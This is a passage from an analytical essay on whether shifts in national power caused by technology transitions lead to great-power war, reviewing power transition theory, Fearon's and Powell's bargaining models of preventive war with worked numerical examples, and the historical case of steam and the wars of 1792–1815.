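The effect on national power is slower still, because a lead in technology usually adds only a little to growth each year. If a rising state has 70 percent of the leader's output and grows one percentage point faster, it will take about 36 years to catch up. If it grows two points faster, it will take about 18. No single year makes a large difference to who would win a war, and the leader has time to train engineers, find allies or come to terms. This makes a slow shift less likely to provoke a war than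 a sudden one, although a long decline can still alarm a government that expects it to continue.

China's rise was much faster than this. Kang puts its average growth from 1990 to 2019 at 9.5 percent a year, about seven points faster than the United States. At that pace, a state with 70 percent of the leader's output would catch up in five or six years. He also cites Ding's estimate that 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity, with the rest coming from more labour, capital and schooling. Much of this gain came from Chinese firms adopting methods that richer countries already used. The fastest shifts in power may therefore happen when a very large country adopts existing technologies, possibly long after the leading economies have finished their own transition.

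Governments can see slow shifts in power through economic statistics, but they may watch the wrong statistics. In the 1980s, many Americans saw Japan's success in electronics as a sign that it would overtake the United States, which it never did. If Ding is right, a government that judges its rivals by their most advanced industries will sometimes fear a shift in power that will not happen. It may also miss a real shift, because a country can fall behind in the ordinary use of technology while its laboratories still lead the world.

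## Whether shifts in the balance of power lead to war

A technology transition that changes which state is strongest raises the risk of war only if such changes make great powers more likely to fight (premise 2). Political scientists test this premise by comparing pairs of states whose relative strength was changing with pairs whose relative strength was stable. Most of these tests start from power transition theory.

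### Catching up with the leader

In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski pictured the international system as a pyramid, with one dominant state at the top, a few great powers below it and many weaker states at the bottom. The dominant state and its friends set the rules on trade, territory and diplomacy and benefit most from them. Some great powers accept the rules, but others are dissatisfied, usually because they grew strong after the rules were made.

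Organski thought that before industrialisation a state gained power mainly by conquest or alliance. Industry gave it a way to grow from within, and countries industrialised at different times. A large country that starts late can multiply its output in a few decades while the leader, which has already industrialised, grows slowly. If such a state is dissatisfied, war becomes most likely as it approaches parity with the leader. Until then, the challenger knows it would lose, and the leader has no need to fight a rival that gives way.

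Balance-of-power theorists predict the opposite. They think equality keeps the peace because no state can count on winning, and that the danger comes when one state grows much stronger than the rest. Both sides agree that the outcome of an even contest is uncertain, but they disagree about whether the uncertainty deters governments or tempts them. Balance-of-power theorists also think alliances protect the peace by restoring equality, whereas in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim 1992), which revises Organski's theory, an ally can lift a challenger to parity and so make war more likely.

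Organski limited his claim in two ways that later writers sometimes forget. He thought that once all the major states had industrialised, "great and sudden shifts in national power" would become rarer and scholars would need a new theory. Kim and Gates (2015) also point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that in 1958 he foresaw China's rise but was cautious about predicting a war with the United States.

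### Counting the pairs that fought

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) tested the theory statistically over about a century up to 1975. They measured power by gross national product. They looked at periods of about twenty years, because they thought relative power needed that long to change enough to cause a war. In each period, the contenders were the strongest state and any other with at least 80 percent of its output, or the three strongest states if no other came that close. They treated two contenders as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output, and recorded an overtaking if one passed the other during the period. They counted only severe great-power wars.

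Organski and Kugler found that war broke out in five of the ten pairs of contenders where one overtook the other, and in none of the ten pairs where neither did. They found no such relationship when they included all the great powers, which suggested that overtaking mattered only among the strongest states.

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), the Dutch researchers Houweling and Siccama raised serious objections to this procedure and repeated the analysis. They divided 1816–1975 into eight periods of about twenty years, to avoid choosing periods that suited the dates of the wars. They replaced output with an index of national capabilities by the political scientists Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, and they counted every great-power war. *Escalation to world war* (1992) gives their detailed counts.

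| Pairs of states in a period | Organski and Kugler, contenders | Houweling and Siccama, three or four strongest | Houweling and Siccama, all great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 of 4 fought | 2 of 12 fought | 17 of 75 fought |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 18 |
| One overtook the other | 5 of 10 | 8 of 17 | 12 of 26 |

In each of the three versions, about half of the overtaking pairs fought. Among all the great powers, 46 percent of overtaking pairs fought, against 23 percent of other pairs. Among the strongest, the figures were 47 and 16 percent. Pairs that were roughly equal but stayed in the same order fought no more often than unequal pairs, and when Houweling and Siccama required the two states to be within 10 percentage points of each other, only one pair in ten fought. These counts support Organski's claim about overtaking, but not the broader claim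 that parity is dangerous in itself or the balance-of-power claim that it is safe.

The 119 pairs provide much less evidence than 119 independent cases would, because one large war produces many pairs. The eleven warring pairs among the strongest states come from five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and Korea. Some coding choices also favor the theory. When a state joins the great powers with a higher score than an existing member, Houweling and Siccama count it as having overtaken that member. The United States joins their list in 1900, so its war with Germany in 1917–18 counts as a war between an overtaking pair. But the United States stayed out of that war for almost three years, and German submarine attacks did more to bring it in than any change in the ranking.

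The timing is also uncertain. Houweling and Siccama count an overtaking and a war as connected if they fall in the same period, whichever came first. This does not affect the world wars, because two of the periods end in 1914 and 1939. But France and Germany both count as states in transition in 1856–75, and Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870–71 created the larger German state that France then faced. Houweling and Siccama call their design "rather primitive" and say that researchers have no theory of how quickly a war should follow a shift in power.

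They also argue that a war between two states is more likely to grow into a world war when power is widely dispersed, because no state is strong enough to stop it. In 1875 Britain and Russia warned Bismarck against attacking France again, and he backed off. In both 1914 and 1939 Britain's share of the great powers' capabilities was lower than at any earlier time since 1816, and in both crises it at first waited to see what would happen. A technology transition that spread power more evenly could therefore make wars larger without giving any state a new reason to start one.

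### Allies and dissatisfaction

Kim tested the theory on the period 1648–1815, before industrialisation could have raised any country's rank among the powers. He built an index of national power from army size, population and naval strength, then adjusted it for the support each side could expect from allies. War was more likely when the two sides were close to equal in power.

In Kim's worked example, the weaker side rises from 15 percent of the stronger side's power, the lowest ratio in his data, to equality, and the probability of war increases from 0.62 to 0.96. The starting figure is too high to be a realistic risk because the example leaves out the model's other terms, so the change in the odds is more informative. A rise from 15 percent to equality multiplies the odds of war by about fourteen, but a rise from 70 percent to equality multiplies them by only about 2.6. If a pair of rivals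 at 70 percent had a 5 percent chance of war, reaching equality would raise it to about 12 percent.

Kim had to leave out Austria, Prussia, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire because he lacked naval figures for them, so his sample omits several of the main land powers of the period. He also warns that pairs from the same war are not independent, and ten of his pairs come from 1800–1815. If his result still holds, parity was associated with war even when armies, population and alliances determined power, and the effect does not depend on how the challenger caught up. That would help the argument about technology, because premise 2 would apply to a shift in power from any source. But it would weaken Organski's original claim that the danger belonged to the industrial age.

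Kim and James Morrow (1992) gave the theory a more modest role in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* They observe that governments can see most shifts coming. The leading state can concede a little at a time as its rival grows, so grievances should not build up until they cause an enormous war. For the same reason, equality is not a special point, and a predictable shift should lead to new demands whether the rising state has 70, 100 or 130 percent of the other's strength. In their model, the rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, dislikes the existing settlement and expects small losses from war.

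No government starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, so Kim and Morrow conclude that power transitions cause small wars, some of which spread. They cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey's four reasons why wars with many participants last longer. The two sides tend to be more evenly matched, they fight on several fronts, the members of each coalition struggle to agree on peace terms, and no strong outsider remains to threaten to step in. Their account fits Clauset and colleagues' finding that the size of a war depends largely on what happens after it starts.

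Organski's theory also requires the challenger to be dissatisfied, which is hard to observe. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner measured dissatisfaction by how fast a state built up its armed forces, reasoning that a state that wants to change the existing order will arm unusually fast. Among the great powers, and among some smaller states within their own regions, war was significantly more likely when both the rivals were at parity and the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant state's. However, a state may build up its forces because it already expects a war, in which case the build-up would not show that dissatisfaction caused the war.

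Relatively little of the later evidence concerns great powers, and for states in general, parity may not itself cause conflict. *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (Gibler 2017) argues that most states' relative strength hardly changes after they become independent. Neighbours often became independent at about the same time and in similar conditions, which left them evenly matched and with quarrels to settle. Once Gibler allowed for those conditions, the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared, and he found no link between parity and war at all. This counts heavily against regional versions of the theory such as Lemke and Werner's. It counts less against the result for overtaking, because his argument concerns pairs of states whose relative strength stayed the same.

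### Wars that cause transitions

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of power transition theory. They argue that no state has ever dominated Europe or the wider world for long enough to shape it to its own advantage, so there was no dominant power to overtake. They find that transitions are rare, mostly peaceful, and seldom caused by differences in economic growth. Rising and dominant states seldom fight each other, and when they do, their main aim is not to defend or change the international order. They also think the theory reverses cause and effect, because wars have more often caused transitions than resulted from them.

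Lebow and Valentino's claim that power transitions are rare seems to contradict Houweling and Siccama, who recorded an overtaking in 26 of 119 cases. The difference is largely one of definition, since Houweling and Siccama count any instance of one great power passing another. Lebow and Valentino's point that economic growth seldom produces transitions matters more here. If they are right, technology can seldom have produced transitions either, and premises 1 and 2 would rarely apply together even if each were true.

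Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, uses data on 94 wars since 1648 to argue that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fight mainly for security or material gain. Most often they fight for standing, meaning their rank and the respect it brings. He regards this as evidence against power transition theory, but the test is doubtful because a rising state that feels others do not give it its due is very close to what Organski meant by a dissatisfied one. A Washington Monthly (2016) article that draws on the same data says the theory holds that war between rising and dominant powers is "all but inevitable", but Organski and Kugler's own figures show that half of the overtaking contenders stayed at peace.

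The argument that wars cause power shifts, rather than the reverse, is stronger. The Second World War ruined Germany and Japan and left the United States and the Soviet Union far ahead of everyone else, a larger change in the ranking than any decade of peaceful growth had produced. But transitions can still cause other wars. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure each shift before the fighting starts, which Houweling and Siccama did for the world wars but not for the other wars.

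Recent work focuses more on how international order changes than on counting wars. He and Paul (2026) distinguish changes in the distribution of power among the great powers from changes in institutions and in the system as a whole. They accept that crises and wars often drove past changes in the distribution of power, but argue that peaceful change is still possible between the United States and China, partly because of nuclear deterrence. Organski thought nuclear weapons made no difference. The data cannot settle this, but the last period in Houweling and Siccama's study, 1966–75, offers a hint that they might. The United States, the Soviet Union and China were all involved in power transitions in those years, and none of them fought another top-ranking power.

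### What counts as power

All of these results depend on how the researcher measures power, because the measure determines which states overtook which, and when. Total output, which Organski and Kugler used, is simple and reflects how much a government could draw on in a long war. But it can give a poor, populous country the same weight as a rich, small one. In 1840 China had a much greater total output than Britain and still lost the First Opium War, because most of its output went on feeding its own population. Total output also puts the United States ahead of Britain from the 1870s. On that measure neither Britain nor Germany had the world's largest economy in 1914, which makes it hard to describe their war as one between a challenger and the dominant power.

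The most common alternative is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars and states. The index averages a state's shares of the world total on six measures, including population and steel production. Milner and Solstad based their measure of how concentrated power was on it. The index suits the age of coal and steel but gives odd results for later decades. It shows the Soviet Union passing the United States in the early 1970s and China doing so in the mid-1990s, when American forces had no equal. By market value, the American economy has stayed ahead throughout. A researcher who relies on the index would conclude that two power transitions took place at the top after 1945, both without a war between the states concerned.

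The index is also bad at predicting who wins military disputes. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), found that the ratio of two states' scores predicted the outcome barely better than always guessing the most common result. Governments are therefore unlikely to have based decisions about war on anything closely resembling the index.

Michael Beckley's alternative measure of power, which Ding uses to defend the Japanese case, multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which lowers the scores of large but poor countries. By this measure the United States is well ahead of China, but by GDP adjusted for price differences between countries, China has been ahead since the mid-2010s. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the largest power transition of the century has already happened or may never happen.

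Technology transitions make the balance of power harder to measure. Steel production and energy use reflected the technologies of the late nineteenth century, but they miss most of what computing added to a country's strength. An index designed for one general-purpose technology will therefore misdate the next power shift.

### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

In the best-known count, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison found sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. In *Destined for War* (2017), he called the danger in such cases "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. The four peaceful cases were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early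 twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany since the 1990s.

Twelve in sixteen is 75 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 48 and 93 percent. A more serious problem is that Allison's cases have no comparison group. Great powers in early modern Europe fought one another so often that many pairs whose relative power was not changing would also have gone to war. Houweling and Siccama's figures are less striking, but they have a comparison group. Some of Allison's cases also last a century or more, which allows much more time for a war than a twenty-year period does.

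Allison's choice of cases is also open to dispute. Japan had less than a quarter of American output in 1941, and the Soviet Union never reached half of it by most estimates. Neither would have been a rising power at parity in Organski's sense, but Allison counts the first case as a war and the second as a peace. He treats Russia as the rising power in the Crimean War, although its industry was falling behind that of Britain and France. His list has no separate case for Germany and Russia before 1914, who went to war, or for China and Japan around 2010, when China passed Japan without a war. Leaving out such cases could raise or lower the share of cases that end in war.

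Allison's coding is easiest to question where a case's outcome depends on the dates chosen. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from his research centre at Harvard, counts Portugal and Spain as a peaceful case because the pope mediated between them and both crowns cared more about their legitimacy than about the balance of power. The resulting Treaty of Tordesillas divided the lands outside Europe between them in 1494. But the two had fought in 1475–79, partly over the Castilian throne and partly over trade with Africa, so an earlier starting date would turn the case into a war.

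The file also shows why the list provides little evidence about technology. The shift between France and the Habsburgs, for example, came when Charles of Spain, who had already inherited most of his lands, was elected Holy Roman emperor in 1519. No new industry was involved. Of the nine cases from the middle of the nineteenth century onwards, when industry could have changed the ranking of powers, six ended in war. The two cases since 1945 did not.

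### Which state attacks

Even if shifts in power raise the risk of war, the counts of pairs do not show which side starts it or why. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, reviewed four decades of work on Organski's theory and judged that it had generally made progress. They found it weakest on when transition wars happen, who starts them, and what causes them. Organski at first expected the challenger to attack before it caught up with the leading state, while *The War Ledger* placed the wars after the challenger had overtaken it. A state about to become the strongest also has an obvious reason to wait.

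Two later theories name different aggressors.

| Theory | Likely aggressor | When the danger peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Organski | a rising, dissatisfied state | as it reaches parity with the leader |
| Dale Copeland | the strongest military power, if it expects a steep decline | while it is still ahead |
| Michael Beckley | a rising state whose growth has stalled | soon after its rise slows |

Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that the state with the strongest armed forces starts a preventive war when it believes its decline will be deep and inevitable. This belief is most likely when the state leads in military power but has a smaller population or economy than its rival, since the rival will then probably outgrow it. If there are only two great powers, a declining state has one opponent to beat and may attack even if the two are about equal. If there are several, it has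 to be much stronger than each of the others, because the other powers could turn on it after a costly war. Why a bargain cannot always avert a preventive war is a separate question.

Dong Sun Lee, who examined fourteen power shifts among great powers over the past two centuries, argues that a declining state is likely to attack if its army has a plan for a quick victory by manoeuvre, and likely to stay at peace if it expects a long war of attrition. This helps to explain why so many declining powers accept their decline. Another reason is that they may notice it too late to fight to prevent it. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* (2025) that dominant powers often fail to identify a challenger in time, partly because a rising state may go out of its way to accommodate them while it is still weak.

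Beckley, in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), agrees with Copeland that fear of decline is the motive but attributes it to the challenger. Years of fast growth raise a country's ambitions and alarm its neighbours. If growth then slows sharply, the government can no longer expect to get what it wants by waiting, and it may try to take it while it can. Beckley found that great powers since the late nineteenth century tended to repress dissent at home and expand abroad when their fast growth slowed. Much of this expansion consisted of colonies, tariffs and naval building, so his evidence is better for aggressive behaviour than for great-power war. Japan's growth collapsed after 1990 without any such reaction, though Japan was a democracy under American protection.

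Houweling and Siccama's study offers some indirect support for Beckley. It also tested a theory by Doran, who expects war when a state's share of power reaches a turning point, which can be a peak, a low or a moment when its rise or decline begins to slow. Among pairs of the strongest states, 11 of the 20 with a turning point fought, and none of the 16 without one did. Turning points fit the wars among these pairs better than overtaking did. However, Doran's turning points include lows as well as peaks, so the result is not specific to rising states that stall. He also identifies them by fitting a curve to the whole record, whereas a government in the middle of a slowdown cannot know whether its power has peaked or its rise has only paused.

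Germany in 1914 fits all three theories. It was overtaking Britain, had Europe's strongest army, and feared that Russia's growth would soon end its advantage. The theories disagree about where the danger lies today. In Organski's theory, it would come from a dissatisfied China that draws level with the United States, and in Copeland's, from an American government that expects to fall behind for good. In Beckley's, the risk would be greatest if China's growth faltered before it caught up. A technology transition that sped up Chinese growth would therefore raise the danger according to the first two theories and lower it, at least for a time, according to the third.

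## Why a state might fight before its rival grows stronger

Copeland and Beckley both blame war on governments that expect their position to worsen and would rather fight now than later. But such a government could instead ask its rival for concessions in return for peace, and the rival has good reason to grant them because war would hurt both sides. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that any explanation of war must show why the two sides fail to strike such a bargain.

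Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each. The rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The rising state can expect 30 from a war (40 minus 10) and the declining state 50 (60 minus 10). Any division that gives the rising state between 30 and 50 leaves both better off than fighting, and the more damage a war would do, the wider this range is.

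Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. The first is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own forces and resolve, and each gains by bluffing, so either may misjudge what the other will accept. The second is the commitment problem. Both governments can see a bargain they prefer to war, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. This problem can lead to war even when both governments agree on who would win.

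Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that misjudgement is an odd explanation for some wars. In the 1930s Britain made Hitler a series of concessions while it was very unsure of his aims. It went to war after it became more certain of them and decided that it could not accommodate him.

### Fearon's condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, two states bargain over the same stake in every period, without end. We can treat the periods as years. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake every year from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ this year and rises to p₂ next year, where it stays, and both governments know this.

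The result depends on three assumptions. The rising state makes all the offers, it can concede no more in one year than that year's whole stake, and it cannot bind itself to concede anything later. Once it has grown stronger, it will therefore demand as much as the declining state will tolerate without fighting. The declining state foresees this and attacks in the first year if:

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²c

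Here δ is the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year, and c is the declining state's cost of war, in units of one year's total stake.

If δ = 0.95 and c = 10, holding the whole stake for ever is worth 20 times one year's stake, because later years count for less. If the rising state's chance of winning is 0.40, a war gives the declining state 60 percent of 20, minus the cost of 10, which leaves 2. If that chance rises to 0.50 in one year, a later war would give the declining state nothing (half of 20, minus 10), so the rising state could then demand everything. The most the rising state can offer to prevent war now is the first year's stake, worth 1. Since 2 is more than 1, the declining state attacks. The left side of the formula is 0.95 × 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.075, which is above the threshold of 0.025.

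Both states would be better off than in a war if the rising state gave its rival slightly more than a tenth of the stake every year. But after the shift the rising state would have no reason to keep doing so, and its rival knows this. Fearon points out that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept". In 1991, for example, the United States did not fear an Iraqi invasion, but it had reason to fear the bargaining power Iraq would have if it controlled much of the Gulf's oil.

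If the same rise is spread over ten years, at 0.01 a year, the states stay at peace. The declining state's value of fighting then falls by only 0.2 a year, and the rising state can make up for that by conceding 29 percent of the stake in the first year, slightly less each year after that, and 20 percent in the tenth. A rise over two years, at 0.05 a year, is still too fast, because even the whole stake for both years is worth only 1.95 to the declining state, less than the 2 it expects from war. Peace becomes possible if the rise takes three years.

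| Rise in the chance of winning | δ | c | δp₂ − p₁ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 in one year | 0.95 | 10 | 0.075 | 0.025 | war |
| 0.40 to 0.45, first of two equal steps | 0.95 | 10 | 0.0275 | 0.025 | war |
| 0.40 to 0.41, first of ten equal steps | 0.95 | 10 | −0.0105 | 0.025 | peace |
| 0.40 to 0.50 in one year | 0.95 | 100 | 0.075 | 0.25 | peace |
| 0.40 to 0.41, first of ten equal steps | 0.99 | 10 | 0.0059 | 0.001 | war |

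The row with a cost of 100 can represent nuclear war. That cost is five times the value of everything in dispute, so the declining state would keep the peace by surrendering the whole stake, however fast its rival rose. This is a weakness of the model, since a real rising state would also fear nuclear war and might not dare to demand so much. The decision also depends on the cost that leaders expect, which will be much lower if they believe the war would stay limited.

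The last row shows how much the outcome depends on patience. With δ = 0.99, a government cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and even a rise of one point a year leads to war. In this example, the ten-year rise stays peaceful only if δ is below about 0.983. This effect has some experimental support. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) cites a laboratory game by Tingley in which players fought more preventive wars when the future counted for more.

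Parity has no special importance in the formula. With δ = 0.95 and c = 10, a rising state that starts with a 10 percent chance of winning provokes a war by gaining a little over three percentage points in a year, while one that starts at 40 percent has to gain almost five. The declining state has more to lose when it is far ahead. This result is closer to Copeland's view than to Organski's, and it is consistent with Kim and Morrow's claim that parity is not a turning point.

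### Powell's more general condition

Powell showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting, and let B be the value of the whole stake over time. Bargaining is certain to fail if:

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The bargaining surplus is what the two states would save between them by not fighting. War follows when the extra amount the rising state could secure by fighting next year instead of this year is larger than that surplus.

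Fearon's model also treats the loss from war as a fixed amount, c, which becomes trivial compared with an endless future if the governments are patient enough. Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the stake. For very patient governments, the rising state's chance of winning must then increase by more than d/(1 − d) to cause a war. If war destroys 10 percent of the stake, the increase must exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys 20 percent, the increase must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no increase is large enough.

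*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) extends the analysis to shifts that last many periods. It shows that a persistent shift can cause war even if it is relatively slow, and that the war may come only after a delay. Very patient governments care more about the total shift than the yearly one, because a few years of generous concessions matter little to them compared with a permanent loss. The delay can arise in Fearon's model too. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.40 to 0.44 in the first year and to 0.50 in the second, concessions can keep the peace in the first year but not in the second. Krainin presents his result as a link between bargaining models and the long shifts that power transition theory describes.

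Powell's condition also covers pre-emption. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power if the first strike confers a large advantage. If war would destroy 20 percent of the stake, this advantage alone would make bargaining fail only if a state's chance of winning were more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. Fearon doubts that bargaining often fails this way. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks that such beliefs do more harm by narrowing the range of possible settlements.

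Another kind of commitment problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that states never fight over such things if each small concession changes their military prospects only slightly. War requires a jump in those prospects, such as when one side gains a mountain pass. Powell calculates that the jump must be fairly large if war destroys part of what the states are fighting over.

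Powell adds a mechanism that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may prefer one war to paying that cost forever. If deterrence uses up a tenth of each year's stake and the discount factor δ is 0.95, the total discounted cost equals two years' stakes. A war that would remove the threat for less than that looks cheaper than deterrence. A new technology that made armed forces much more expensive could therefore give a government a reason to fight even if its rival grew no stronger relative to it.

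### Hidden and uncertain shifts

In Fearon's model, both governments know how much stronger the rising state will become, and neither can change it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investment, not from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, it can deter it by threatening a preventive war. War becomes possible when a state can arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, because its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description, since the United States justified it largely by weapons programmes that inspectors afterwards failed to find.

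This argument applies only partly to technology transitions. A country's power stations, factories and engineering graduates are hard to hide, and no government would stop adding to them because a rival objected. Rivals may find it easier to deter a weapons programme that uses a new technology, if they can observe it. The greater risk is probably a secret military application of a technology that is spreading openly.

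Uncertainty can also favour peace. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, Bas and Schub (2017) modelled governments that have to estimate future shifts in power from their own and their rivals' past and present strength. Commitment problems still caused wars in this model, but less often than in models where governments can foresee these shifts. A government that is unsure whether its rival will overtake it has less reason to accept the certain losses of a war.

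According to *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), a less likely but more extreme power shift is more dangerous than a likelier, milder one. This matters for new technologies because governments may see a small chance of a breakthrough that would greatly shift power and a much larger chance of ordinary growth.

### Concessions, reassurance and allies

A rising state that fears a preventive attack has an interest in limiting its own gains. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that acquired territory was expected to let the others acquire some too, which reduced their reason to attack it. Compensation works only if states can transfer the sources of power. The skills and institutions that let a country make wide use of a general-purpose technology are harder to hand over than land. A government could share a design or license a machine, but if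 Ding is right about skills, its rival would gain little without trained engineers.

In Fearon's model, whatever one state gains the other loses. *Hedging for Better Bets* instead models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. The declining state can learn more about those aims through limited containment, short of war. Containment gives a hostile rival less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes a more reliable sign of good intentions. The result is some competition even between states with compatible goals, but no preventive war, even when the shift in power is large.

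A declining state can also look for allies. An ally that will still be there after the shift lowers the rising state's chance of winning a war then, so the declining state loses less by waiting. In the worked example, an ally that held the increase to four points instead of ten would be enough to prevent the war. But alliances have their own commitment problem, because the ally may decide not to fight when the time comes. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, proposes that the motive for preventive war is stronger when a government expects to lose military power quickly, to end up far behind and to face a war later anyway. A reliable ally would ease some of these fears. The expectation of a later war does not appear in Fearon's basic model, where the declining state gives way after the shift.

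### Evidence from wars and experiments

A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". If he was right, preventive motives were common, though governments that attack often call their wars defensive. Such a motive is also not enough to cause a war. Fearon himself thinks fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to take risks in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

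The theory is hard to test statistically because it concerns what leaders expect, while the usual data record only the power that states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model to forecast states' future power, and from this estimated each state's future chance of winning a war against each rival. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning, the more likely the rival was to start a war against it. This is better evidence for the commitment problem than the counts of overtaking pairs, because it concerns the expected shift and identifies the attacker. But the model's forecasts are not the leaders' own, and a result for states in general may not hold for great powers.

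*Preventive war and sovereign debt* comes closer to that group. It extends Douglas Lemke's earlier study of preventive war, which covered pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992, and presents evidence that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely. One might expect the opposite, since expensive borrowing also makes a war harder to pay for. However, the historical evidence concerns debt, so the claim about improbable, extreme shifts remains a theoretical result.

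Experiments can isolate the mechanism more cleanly, though with students or other volunteers instead of governments. Abbink and colleagues had pairs of players bargain over a sum of money in two rounds. In each round, the rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. The declining player was likely to win a fight in the first round but lose one in the second. A fight in either round was for the total prize of both rounds and cost each player a fixed amount. Only the declining player could start a fight, so nobody fought out of fear of attack.

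In theory, the declining player should fight in the first round if twice its chance of winning, minus the cost, exceeds one round's prize. With an 80 percent chance and a cost of 0.4, for example, it expects 1.2 from fighting, but the rising player can offer at most 1. Players fought less often when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, when they could exchange messages first, and when they met the same partner repeatedly. But the differences were much smaller than the theory predicts, so some players fought when they should have made peace, and others made peace when they should have fought. High costs had the clearest effect, almost eliminating preventive wars when the rising player offered as much as it could in the first round.

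### How fast a technology would have to shift power

We can apply the condition to the growth rates in the earlier section on the balance of power. Suppose, crudely, that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two rivals' combined output. A state with 70 percent of the leader's output then has about a 41 percent chance of winning. If it grows two percentage points faster than the leader, that chance rises by about half a percentage point in the first year. If it grows seven points faster, as China did relative to the United States between 1990 and 2019, the chance rises by a little over one and a half points.

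With c = 10 and δ = 0.95, the rising state would have to gain almost five points in a year to provoke an attack, so both cases are peaceful. With δ = 0.99, the limit falls to just over half a point. The slower state stays just below it, but the faster one exceeds it. Ordinary diffusion of a general-purpose technology is therefore a weak reason for preventive war unless governments are very patient or expect to lose little by fighting.

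The calculation does not depend on where the new strength comes from. A conquest, an inheritance or a new alliance that added five points in a year would be as dangerous as an invention that did the same. For a technology transition to cause war in this way, it would have to greatly change military prospects within a few years, or lead a rival to suspect that such a change was happening in secret. The rival would also have to think a war worth fighting.

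## Five technology transitions compared with the wars around them

We can check the historical record for a technology transition that shifted power fast enough to provoke a preventive war. Since the late eighteenth century, five groups of technologies have spread through the leading economies: cotton machinery, iron and steam; railways; electricity, steel and chemicals; mass production and the internal combustion engine; and computing. For each group, we can ask when it came into wide use, whether it changed relative power, whether a great-power war followed, and whether leaders' words show that this change led them to fight.

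The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing from 1750 to 1980, which allows a rough comparison of relative power over most of this period. The early figures are uncertain and manufacturing is not the same as power, but we would expect new industrial technology to affect manufacturing first.

### Steam and the wars of 1792–1815

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam spread slowly. The historian John Kanefsky estimated that in 1800 it supplied about a fifth of the mechanical power in British industry, while water wheels supplied most of the rest. Steam did not match water until about 1830. Cotton spinning moved into factories in the 1780s, but most of those mills ran on water. On Bairoch's figures, Britain and France each had a little over 4 percent of world manufacturing in 1800. By 1830 Britain's share had more than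 doubled, while France's had reached only about 5 percent. Most of the shift in power that people associate with steam therefore came after the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars had begun.

France declared war on Austria in April 1792. The Girondins, the most warlike politicians in Paris, expected a war to expose traitors at home, and Louis XVI agreed partly because he hoped a defeat would restore his power. The Austrian and Prussian governments thought the Revolution had wrecked the French army. Britain entered in early 1793, after French troops had occupied what is now Belgium. None of these decisions depended on industry. The sudden change in military power came later in 1793 from a political innovation. The French government began conscripting young men on a huge scale and soon had about three-quarters of a million soldiers.

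Britain's decision to go to war in 1803 looks more like Fearon's preventive war. Britain and France had made peace the year before, and British ministers watched Napoleon use the peace to extend his control in Europe and rebuild his fleet. They declared war before the fleet was ready. But the ships they feared were wooden sailing ships, which France had been building for more than a century.

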